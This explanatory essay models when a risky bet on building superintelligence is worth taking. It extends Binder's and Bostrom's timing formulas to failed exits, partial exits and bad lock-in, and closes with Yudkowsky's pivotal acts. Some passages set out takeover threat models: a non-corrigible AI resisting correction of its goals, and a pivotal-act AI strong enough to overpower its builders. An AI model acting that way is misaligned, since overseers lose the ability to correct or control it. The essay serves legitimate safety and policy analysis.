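# When a risky bet on AI safety fails, half succeeds or locks in a bad regime

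## The choice between a short spike in risk and a long exposure to it

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny. People who study such catastrophes pay particular attention to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might cause an existential catastrophe, but one that served human interests might prevent several by helping to defend against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and hostile AI systems.

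Some strategies for advanced AI accept a higher chance of catastrophe now in order to have a much lower one later. A company or government might build superintelligence before anyone fully knows how to make it safe, arguing that every year without its protection is also risky. The aim is to reach a secure state, in which the yearly chance of existential catastrophe is close to zero and stays there. Some versions of this gamble rely on a pivotal act, a single action, usually by one group using AI, that decisively raises the chance of a good outcome, for instance by stopping all rival projects.

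Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that had predicted dire outcomes from AI the year before, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. Anyone choosing between a risky bet and a delay that long has to weigh a short spike in risk against a long exposure to it.

### State risk and transition risk

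State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes once, in moving from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The distinction appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The philosopher Toby Ord later used it in *The Precipice* (2020).

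*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the situation with AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a short spike in risk and a long exposure to it. The untreated disease is unlikely to kill on any one day, but the risk accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk on the day of the operation, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years. Whether to operate now also depends on whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

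State risk gives a reason to leave the dangerous condition as soon as possible. Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay, because the right timing depends on whether waiting makes the step safer. Superintelligence involves both, since building it is a transition and going without it leaves humanity exposed to all the other risks. Ord pictures the present as a narrow ledge with a drop on one side. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that humanity has to cross this dangerous span and that stepping back is not an option.

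The hazard is the yearly chance of catastrophe, and even a small hazard adds up to a large risk over a long period. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and less than one chance in ten thousand of surviving ten thousand. Ord considers a species that could last for billions of years. Over that time even a small constant hazard makes extinction almost certain, which is why people who care about the distant future can find a dangerous way of ending the hazard attractive.

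### Binder's model

In 2021, Binder proposed a small model with three components for working out how much danger is acceptable in the exit and when humanity should attempt it. Bostrom cites it as a minimalist treatment of the trade-off.

Without superintelligence, humanity faces a constant hazard *x*. The chance of surviving until time *t* is then e^(−*xt*).

At any time, humanity can launch a superintelligence. With probability *q*(*t*) the system is unaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human interests, and humanity goes extinct. Otherwise the system is aligned and humanity reaches the secure state. Safety work lowers *q* over time.

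The only goal is to maximise the chance of reaching the secure state. For a launch at time *t* that chance is the probability of surviving until *t* multiplied by the probability that the launch goes well:

P(*t*) = e^(−*xt*) × (1 − *q*(*t*))

The best moment is where P stops rising. Differentiating gives

P′(*t*) = e^(−*xt*) × [−*q*′(*t*) − *x*(1 − *q*(*t*))]

and setting this to zero gives the rule

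−*q*′ / (1 − *q*) = *x*

The left side is the proportional improvement in the chance of a safe launch from waiting a little longer. The right side is the hazard, the risk that comes with waiting. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going well and another year of research would raise that to 81.6%, a proportional improvement of 2%. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly better. It is time to launch once the yearly improvement has shrunk to the size of the hazard.

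To get a number for the acceptable risk, the model needs a shape for *q*. Binder assumes that it falls by a constant proportion *r* each year, so that −*q*′ = *rq*. Putting this into the rule gives *rq* = *x*(1 − *q*), and so

*q* = *x* / (*x* + *r*)

This is the largest risk that humanity should accept, so waiting is better until the risk falls to this threshold. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. With a hazard of 1% a year, it is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent turned out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

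The table applies the formula to a launch that would carry an illustrative 20% risk today, with the risk falling by 10% a year. Launching today would give an 80% chance of success in every row.

| Hazard per year | Largest acceptable risk | Best delay | Chance of reaching the secure state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |

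On the same assumptions, a fourteen-year delay, roughly what the AI Futures Project proposes, would give about a 94% chance at the middle hazard and 83% at the highest. Both are better than the chances from launching at once.

In the model, waiting forever is never the best choice. If the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, extinction is eventually certain, and even a gamble with a small chance of success is better than that. Waiting can at best make the launch perfectly safe, so a delay is not worthwhile if the chance of surviving it is lower than the chance of a successful launch today. If the chance of success today is 80%, no delay longer than about 220 years is worthwhile at a hazard of 0.1% a year, and none longer than about 22 years at 1%.

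### How far the answer depends on the inputs

Nobody knows *x* to within a factor of ten. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) added up Ord's estimates for asteroids and other natural dangers, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, and got a state risk of about 0.003% a year. This is the first row of the table, where a launch must be almost perfectly safe. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other future technologies are far higher, and McAleese combined them into a risk of about 8% this century. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 0.08% a year, close to the middle row.

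Spreading the risk evenly over time is questionable, though. McAleese classes these as transition risks, which arrive with the technology that causes them. A delay that ends before cheap engineered pathogens exist would add very little risk, while one that lasts through their arrival could add several per cent at once. McAleese sees this as the main argument for hurrying, because an aligned superintelligence that came first could guide humanity through the later transitions. McAleese also points out that hurrying leaves less time to make the superintelligence safe.

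In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes the state risks before superintelligence to be low compared with the transition risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10^22 detectable stars and no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a bare star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, something usually stops civilisations at about this stage. Superintelligence is a poor candidate, because a rogue system that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did so. Other dangers would then have to be much larger than they look, and a larger *x* favours an earlier launch. The argument has a large gap, because the hard step may be the origin of life, which is already behind us. One member of the group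 also replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without going on to colonise anything.

The shape of *q* matters as much as the size of *x*. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point until the problem was solved some fifty years later. With such steady progress, −*q*′ / (1 − *q*) never falls below 1% a year. A hazard of 0.1% a year is always lower than that, so the rule favours waiting until the work is finished. Binder's constant proportion gives a different answer because it assumes diminishing returns, with each year removing less risk than the one before. McAleese calls the estimates of initial risk and yearly progress very uncertain, and lists diminishing returns among the factors that could change them.

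In Binder's formula, slower progress on safety raises the acceptable risk, because there is less to gain from waiting. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the acceptable risk at a hazard of 0.1% would rise from 1% to 9%. A government that neglected safety research could therefore cite its own neglect as a reason to launch. But the formula takes the rate of progress as given. Where more funding or more researchers could speed up progress, it may be better to do that and keep waiting.

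### An actor that fears for its own survival

So far *x* has been the hazard to humanity, but few governments or companies reason that way. A state can lose a war, or its people and ideals can perish, while humanity survives. For a state that counts such a loss as final, the relevant hazard includes every way it could be destroyed, so it must be larger than the hazard to humanity. A government under threat of nuclear war might put its own hazard near 1% a year even in fairly peaceful times. By Binder's formula, it would then launch at a risk of 9%, while humanity, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, should wait until the risk falls to 1%.

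In the illustration above, such a government would launch after about 8 years instead of 30. With humanity's own hazard of 0.1%, launching early gives about a 90% chance of reaching the secure state, compared with 96% for waiting. A government could make this choice without being reckless or mistaken about the danger, because the launch gives it a protection that the rest of humanity needs much less, while everyone bears the risk.

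Individuals can reason in the same way. Everyone now alive will eventually die, so a person who cares mainly about people living today has a very high hazard to escape. Far larger risks are acceptable in Bostrom's 2026 timing model, which counts only the interests of existing people, than in Binder's.

Binder concludes that publishing a real improvement in safety may raise the total risk. Suppose a launch carries a 12% risk, and the frightened government would wait. If somebody then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 5%, the government launches at once, even though 5% is still too high for humanity.

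How serious this is depends on what would have happened without the technique. If ordinary progress would have brought the risk down to 9% within three years, the government would have launched then anyway, and a launch at 5% is better for everyone. The technique does harm if waiting would have changed the decision, for example because the threat of war passed or the choice moved to a body that weighed the interests of all countries.

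### Two simplifications and what they hide

Binder is open about how much the model leaves out, and two of the simplifications matter most for the gamble.

One is that an attempt to build superintelligence always produces one. Binder argues that this is less restrictive than it looks. Let *V* be the chance of reaching the secure state if nobody makes an attempt now, and suppose an attempt works only with probability *p*. If it does not work, the world is back where it started, with chance *V*. Making the attempt is then worth

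*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*V*

which is greater than *V* exactly when 1 − *q* is greater than *V*. The probability *p* has dropped out. A long shot is worth trying whenever a sure thing would be, provided that a failure costs little. Everything rests on that proviso, because the second *V* in the formula stands for the world after a failed attempt. If the attempt has started an arms race or used up the trust that a later treaty would need, that world has a smaller chance than before, and *p* matters again.

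The other simplification is that all secure states are equally good. In the model, a launch ends either in extinction or in humanity achieving its full potential. Binder notes that some winning outcomes might be much better than others. The model also leaves out futures with vast suffering, which could be worse than extinction. Binder says adding them would be straightforward but would complicate the mathematics.

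These simplifications leave out three outcomes. A failed exit is an attempt that does not reach the secure state and leaves the danger in place, often larger than before. A partial exit lowers the risk or wins a lead over rivals, but only temporarily, so the hazard returns after the world has already taken the risk of the attempt. The third outcome is bad lock-in. Lock-in happens when a distribution of power or values becomes effectively permanent, and it is bad when the regime or values make the future far worse than it could have been. Ord gave Fitch the example of a world in chains, in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives. Such a regime might keep the yearly chance of extinction very low for a very long time.

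## How failed, partial and bad outcomes change the expected value

Adding these three outcomes to the calculation requires a common scale. On this scale, a good secure state is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the value of every other future is set by comparison with those two. For example, a future is worth 0.4 if it is as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of the good secure state and a 60% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

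The continuation value, *W*, is the expected value of the future if nobody takes the gamble now. It accounts for the chances that the world later finds a safer way out, suffers a catastrophe or falls under a bad regime. In Binder's model, where the only outcomes are extinction and a perfect secure state, *W* is the chance of reaching the secure state by waiting.

Let *s* be the chance that the gamble leads to the good secure state, *f* the chance of a failed or partial exit, and *l* the chance of a bad lock-in. Whatever chance remains is the chance of extinction. If a failed or partial exit is worth *Vf* on average and a bad lock-in *Vl*, the gamble is worth

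*s* + *f* × *Vf* + *l* × *Vl*

and it makes sense only if this is greater than *W*. Extinction drops out of the sum because its value is 0. The usual argument for the gamble also sets *f* and *l* to zero, so that everyone who survives the attempt arrives in the good secure state.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose *W* is 0.5 and the gamble carries a 20% chance of extinction. If survival always leads to the good secure state, the gamble is worth 0.8 and is easy to justify. The next case keeps the 20% chance of extinction but divides the remaining 80% among three outcomes.

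| Outcome | Chance | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good secure state | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Failed or partial exit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Bad lock-in | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Extinction | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.44 |

The gamble is now worth 0.44, less than waiting, so a decision-maker should refuse it. The chance of extinction is the same as before, but surviving is worth 0.55 on average (0.44 divided by 0.8) instead of 1. As a result, the highest extinction risk at which the gamble is worth taking falls from 50% to about 9%.

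How likely does the good exit have to be? Hold extinction at 20%, and let failed exits and lock-ins keep their ratio of three to two. Together those two outcomes are then worth 0.28 on average, so the gamble breaks even when

*s* + 0.28 × (0.8 − *s*) = 0.5

which gives an *s* of about 0.38. Nearly half of the survivors would have to reach the good secure state, compared with three in eight in the example.

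A lock-in worth 0.1 is bad but still better than extinction. The next table changes only that value and leaves the other inputs alone.

| Value of the lock-in | Worth of the gamble | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| −3 | −0.18 | 0.65 |

At −0.5 the average survivor's future is worth 0.4, which is less than *W*, so the gamble would be a mistake even if it carried no risk of extinction. At −3 the gamble is worse than certain extinction. Even an accurate estimate of extinction risk isn't enough to make a choice like this one, which also depends on how bad the worst regime could be and how likely it is.

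The formula also shows roughly which improvements are worth having. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from extinction to good exits adds 0.1 to the gamble's expected value, while shifting them to lock-in adds only 0.01, or lowers the expected value if lock-in is worse than extinction. A technique that made an AI reliably obey its owner might shift a good deal of probability from extinction to lock-in, and it would look like a great success if judged only by the chance of extinction.

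The comparison should include the bad outcomes of waiting as well as those of the gamble, though. Suppose *W*, the value of waiting, is set at 0.5 because waiting seems to offer an even chance of the good secure state. If a rival would actually impose a lock-in worth 0.1 in 20 of those 50 percentage points, waiting is worth 0.32, and the same gamble at 0.44 becomes the better choice. Counting tyranny and failure under only one option biases the choice against that option, so people will either wait too long or launch too early.

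### Exits that fail later

Some attempts look successful and go wrong afterwards. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drew a tree of outcomes that allows for this. Its subject is transformative AI, which they define as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people. The tree has four branching points: whether such AI arrives (with probability *p*₁), whether it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃), and, if they do not, whether the system is non-corrigible (*p*₄), meaning that it resists later correction of its goals. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

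*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The term on the right covers systems that were well aligned at launch. They may cause side effects that build up slowly, such as pollutants whose danger emerges only after decades, or they may keep pursuing their original goals in conditions nobody foresaw. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the total is about 19%, and a third of it comes from these delayed failures. Growiec and Prettner offer such figures only as illustrations and say they know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities.

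The chance that the gamble's launch goes well on the day is therefore higher than *s*. If a launch has an 80% chance of producing an aligned system, and one in ten aligned systems later goes wrong beyond repair, *s* is 72%.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what a benevolent planner would do about a risk that nobody can eliminate. A planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to build transformative AI at all. This preference reverses only if the benefit of extra consumption has no upper limit, because the gains from explosive growth can then outweigh the loss of everything. On a scale where the best state is worth 1, the benefit does have an upper limit.

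### What a failed attempt costs

Binder's result that a long shot is as good a bet as a sure thing disappears once failure has a price. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt works, and *G* its worth if it does, with the risk of catastrophe already included. If it fails, the world is left with *W* − *k*, where *k* is the damage done. The attempt is worth

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × (*W* − *k*)

and this is greater than *W* only if

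*p*(*G* − *W*) > (1 − *p*)*k*

For the attempt to be worthwhile, the chance of success times the gain must exceed the chance of failure times the damage, *k*. If *k* is zero, the expected damage is zero and Binder's result holds. Otherwise the chance of success must be above *k* / (*G* − *W* + *k*). With illustrative values of *W* = 0.5 and *G* = 0.8, that minimum is about 6% if the damage is 0.02, 25% if it is 0.1, and 50% if it is 0.3.

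The people making the attempt may bear only a small part of *k*. A company that fails loses its investors' money, while the rest of the world may be left with an arms race or with dangerous technology in more hands. If the company estimates *k* at 0.02 and the true value is 0.3, it will go ahead at a 7% chance of success when everybody else would want at least 50%. The company resembles the frightened government in Binder's model, except that it can share humanity's values completely and still launch too early because it misjudges what a failure would do.

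The damage can also be negative. A failed attempt that did little harm might frighten governments into an agreement they would otherwise have refused, leaving the world better placed than before. Then even an attempt with little chance of success would be worth making, provided that *G* is greater than *W*. But nobody can know in advance that a failure will be instructive and harmless, and an actor whose plan depends on this has an obvious motive to believe it.

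A failed exit may allow another try. If each failure lowers the world's value by 0.1, and *p* and *G* stay the same, being able to try twice lowers the minimum chance of success from 25% to about 23%. The benefit is small because a second failure does as much damage as the first. But a first failure lowers the world's value from 0.5 to 0.4, which leaves less to lose, so the next attempt is worthwhile at a 20% chance of success. After a second failure, the threshold falls to 17%. A group could therefore reasonably refuse a gamble in good times and accept a worse one after a setback. If each successful attempt to build the system also carries its own chance of extinction, a group that keeps trying until something works accepts almost all of that chance.

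*Vf* includes the value of whatever the world can still do after a failure, including trying again. Lock-in permits no second attempt, so *Vl* includes no value from later attempts. If a failed exit and a bad lock-in leave the next generation equally poor and unfree, the failed exit is still much better, because the generation after that may escape. A dictatorship that its subjects could overthrow within a century therefore belongs under *f*, however terrible it is while it lasts.

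### Partial exits and the hazard that remains

After a partial exit, some hazard remains. If the hazard is a constant *h* a year, the expected future is 1/*h* years, the sum of the chances of surviving to each future year. Halving a hazard of 0.2% a year therefore lengthens the expected future from 500 years to 1,000. At a hazard of 0.0001% a year, the expected future would be a million years.

That last figure reflects an estimate of natural extinction risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites work that used the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species to put humanity's natural extinction hazard below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.0001%. A world that faced only natural dangers could expect to last about a million years or more. Halving the hazard from 0.2% looks like very little by comparison.

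In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, and in particular the use of high risk estimates to support it. His simplest model, taken from Ord, gives each century of human existence a value *v* and the same risk *r* of existential catastrophe. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, so the higher the risk, the less value there is to save. A risk of 20% per century makes the future worth four centuries of value, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth nearly a thousand.

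If all of this century's risk is removed and the risk in later centuries stays the same, the gain is exactly *v*, one century's worth of value, whatever the risk was. The gain is this small because the people saved face the same danger in every later century. Cutting the risk to zero for *N* centuries gains only *N* centuries' worth. Even a 90% cut in every century to come, from 20% to 2%, raises the value of the future only from 4 centuries' worth to 49. Assuming a permanent cut is generous for a partial success, since few treaties or technical leads could be expected to last forever.

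Thorstad also considers centuries that grow more valuable as populations and living standards rise. If the *N*th century from now is worth *N*² times the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Growth makes survival more valuable, but least so for pessimists, who think the risk is high.

The way out of this argument is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the enormous value of the future, but argues that the evidence for it is weak. The value also depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risk is 20% a century and eventually falls to 0.01%, then under Thorstad's formula the future is worth about 6,400 centuries if the perils last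 two centuries, about 1,100 if they last ten, and 4 if they last fifty, the same as if they never ended.

Defenders of the gamble can accept all of this. The gamble is an attempt to end the time of perils, so a model in which only a lasting fall in risk has great value supports their case. They don't have to think the fall is likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that two dangerous centuries will lead to the safe level and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever. The expected value is still about 68 centuries, compared with 4 if there is no hope of safety, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance. This reply will not persuade readers who distrust arguments that rely on small chances of huge rewards. Thorstad raises a similar worry when discussing infinite value.

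The dispute affects *W*. If the good secure state lasts a million years, a world stuck forever at a hazard of 0.2% a year would last 500 years on average, which is worth 0.0005 on the scale. A *W* of 0.5 therefore assumes the world has a good chance of a later and safer exit. Someone who thinks only the gamble could end the danger should put *W* close to zero, and would accept almost any version of the gamble in which lock-in was better than extinction. If they think nothing could end the danger, they should put *s* at zero, and the gamble can then offer only partial exits.

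If a later exit is possible, the value of a partial exit is the improved chance of living to see it. Suppose the annual chance of a good exit and the annual hazard are both 0.2%. An exit and a catastrophe are then equally likely to come first, so *W* is 0.5. Permanently halving the hazard raises the chance of reaching the exit to two in three, which would justify running a 25% risk of catastrophe. If the lower hazard lasts only twenty years, the chance rises from 50% to about 51%, and the acceptable risk is roughly 2%. An actor that mistakes a temporary lead for a permanent one could therefore accept more than ten times too much risk. These figures assume that the annual chance of an exit stays constant, but people might raise it by using the twenty safer years well.

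### What the hazard has to do

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the total hazard over all future time. This chance is greater than zero only if *X* is finite, so long-term survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite.

If a hazard starts at 1% a year and falls in proportion to 1/(100 + *t*), where *t* is the number of years from now, it never stops shrinking, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1%. If the hazard instead falls in proportion to the square of that fraction, *X* is 1 and the chance of surviving forever is 37%. In both cases, people alive a few centuries from now would see the danger falling steadily and could not easily tell which path they were on.

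A permanent halt to technological progress fails this test because it freezes the hazard at its present level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers, and with enough repetitions one of them would end in disaster.

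In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Speeding up lowers *X* if it is finite, but a temporary acceleration makes no difference if *X* is infinite, because catastrophe was certain anyway. This result doesn't necessarily support the gamble, because it assumes that every technology speeds up together, including the ones that provide safety.

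Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what happens otherwise. Suppose the hazard is the product of a technology level that grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* and a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + *t*)^(−2), however fast technology grows. If *k* is below 1, *X* is finite and humanity may survive. If faster technological growth raises *k* above 1, *X* becomes infinite and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

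They expect the hazard to fall eventually because, as people become richer, each extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible planner spends a growing share of income on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad criticised an early draft of this argument, and they believe the present version answers the criticism. In the model, the hazard is proportional to *A*^α *x*^β, where *A* is technology and *x* is the share of potential output that people consume, which restraint can lower. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption level while technology grew would see its hazard shrink exponentially. With growth of 2% a year, β = 2, α = 1 and a starting hazard of 0.1%, *X* would be 0.05 and the chance of permanent survival about 95%.

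Much depends on the assumptions that restraint can outpace danger and that someone can exercise it. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum thread about an early draft, objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a society becomes. The planner in the model has no enemies, but where rivals exist, wealth might pay for more dangerous weapons as readily as for safety.

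Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that going faster has an ambiguous effect on transition risks, such as the risk from launching a superintelligence. If each new technology carries the same risk whenever it is introduced, hurrying only brings that risk forward, while stopping would avoid the risks from technologies not yet introduced. In the abstract of a newer version, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives much less support to any particular leap, which may be very dangerous even where steady growth is safe.

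### Counting only people now alive

The calculations so far have weighed humanity's whole future, but Bostrom's timing model counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

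To allow for better or worse lives, Bostrom adds weights for the quality of life before and after the launch, *q*₀ and *q*₁, and writes the yearly chance of dying as *m*₀ before and *m*₁ after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

The weights let us calculate how a bad regime would change the threshold. The table applies the formula to the 1,400-year case and to another of Bostrom's cases, in which life expectancy rises only to 60 years.

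| Quality of life after launch | Threshold if people live 1,400 years | Threshold if people live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the present | 99% | 67% |
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Half the present | 94% | None |
| A tenth of the present | 71% | None |
| Worse than death | None | None |

If a regime made life nine-tenths worse but everyone still got 1,400 years, the threshold would fall only to 71%, because lives would be so long. If a bad regime kept the new medicine for its rulers, most people would be in roughly the 60-year column or below it, where even halving the quality of life removes any reason to launch.

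Bostrom defines the formula only for positive weights, so lives worse than death require going back to the condition behind it, that (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀. If *q*₁ is negative, the left side is at most zero, and no value of *x* can satisfy the condition. A longer life is then worse, because it prolongs the suffering.

Such a regime may be only one possible outcome, as in the earlier gamble worth 0.44. For existing people, that gamble's 30% chance of the good state is worth 420 years. Its 30% chance of a failed exit that leaves ordinary lives of 40 years adds 12, and its 20% chance of a lock-in at a tenth of present quality adds 28. The total is 460 years, more than eleven times the 40 they have now. It would fall to 40 only if life under the lock-in were worse than death by 1.4 times as much as present life is better than death. People who count only themselves can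 therefore rationally take a gamble that is bad for humanity, even when they know about the risk of lock-in.

The *x* in Bostrom's formula is the chance of human extinction. In the paper's conclusions, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100%. Oddly, this counts survival under a hostile machine as a reason to launch. That is reasonable if the survivors' lives have positive value, but if their lives have negative value, their survival is a reason not to launch.

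Forty years is the value of never launching, so the fairer comparison is with launching later. Bostrom models this by letting the risk fall at a steady yearly rate while people go on dying at today's rate. Solving for the best moment gives an acceptable risk of

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. This is nearly Binder's threshold with an individual's chance of dying in place of the hazard to humanity. That chance is 2.5% a year, far above any plausible hazard to the species. If a launch today carries a 50% risk and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, existing people do best to launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%. With a hazard to humanity of 0.1%, Binder's formula would have them wait until the risk was about 2%.

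Launching at the best moment gives existing people about 774 expected years, a modest gain over the 700 from launching immediately. Waiting 21 years also gives about 700, and by then the risk is down to 17%. People who care even a little about later generations therefore have a strong reason to wait well beyond Bostrom's best date, because they lose little from the extra delay and it removes much of the danger to everyone who might come after them.

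Other refinements shift the date but don't reverse the result. Caring less about distant years makes people more cautious. At a discount of 3% a year, the acceptable risk in the same case falls from 32% to 23%, and the delay grows to about 15 years. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test a finished system directly and use it to help with the work. In most of those scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The pause is useful only if somebody will act on the results, and Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests.

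Bostrom warns that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, since nobody controls the timing and a badly executed pause could do more harm than good. The paper also leaves the interests of future generations to later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this restriction unacceptable. He calls it a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown the recommendation if anyone objects. That charge about motive is hard to test. The objection to the restriction itself is stronger. Many existing people care what happens after they die, so a calculation of their remaining years leaves out part of what they themselves want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their children and grandparents, but he expects the two to roughly cancel, and he counts only people now alive.

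Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not address consent. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He proposes that developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A higher life expectancy for the average person does not mean that people have agreed to the risk, and by Bostrom's own account their interests conflict. The old and the sick gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait for a safer one.

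## A pivotal act that fails, half succeeds or buys little time

The damage from a failed attempt depends on what was attempted, and no proposal is more ambitious than a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, defined a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Since about 2021, researchers have mostly reserved the term for good events that secure a win for humanity or make one far more likely. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people learned the term from context and never read the definition, which comes with a warning against using it loosely.

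Yudkowsky wanted a strict definition of "pivotal" because people can argue that almost any project affects the distant future. A paper on robot lorries and unemployment, for example, might slightly reduce the chance of an arms race through several doubtful steps. An event that raised the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but an increase from 50% to 51%, though welcome, would leave humanity facing much the same problem.

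### The case for needing one

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first group with a controllable AGI must use it, while it has few rivals, to prevent anyone else from launching one that destroys the world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He expects that two years after one group has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have one too. If careful groups refrain from building such a system, he argues, they only postpone the disaster, because computing power spreads and algorithms improve until much weaker groups can build it. He adds that building a weak, harmless AI instead does nothing to stop a careless group from building a strong one six months later.

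His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, not as a proposal, and says that every real candidate he knows of is politically unacceptable. Disabling the world's chips would also be needlessly hard to do safely, since the AI would have to operate in the open world, among many details that its designers could not foresee.

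The example is still a useful way to test proposals for building AI safely, by asking whether the method would work on a system strong enough for that job. Yudkowsky thinks most proposals fail this test because the system is either too weak or no longer easy to control. He also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because if a harmless system could stop every dangerous project on Earth, people could probably already do it without one.

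His standard for success is correspondingly low. He would accept an AGI that carried out the pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense for someone who puts the continuation value, *W*, close to zero.

Yudkowsky also counts gentler acts as pivotal, such as an AI scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running them as software (uploading them) at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year, the researchers would have 10,000 years to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. They might still fail, but they would have a far better chance than fifty people racing the rest of the world at the same speed.

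### How an attempt can go wrong

An AI strong enough to stop every rival project is probably strong enough to overpower the people who built it. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its safeguards work. Tests on weaker systems give limited reassurance, because a stronger system has options that the weaker ones lacked. If the AI is not under control, the likely result is extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake and try again.

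The AI might instead prove unable to do the job, and its makers might switch it off before anyone outside notices. In Binder's model, a failure returns the world to where it was before the attempt, and this case comes closest to that. But a powerful system now exists that a thief or a departing employee could take.

Discovery does much more damage. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice. Governments that caught a company preparing to disable their computers could raid it, attack its data centres or rush their own unfinished systems into use before they lost the chance. If a state were behind the plan, the attempt could start a war, and states have reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects even without this provocation. The original danger would remain, and a treaty would be harder to negotiate. The damage from failure,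 *k* in the earlier calculation, could easily be large enough to rule out an attempt with only a moderate chance of success.

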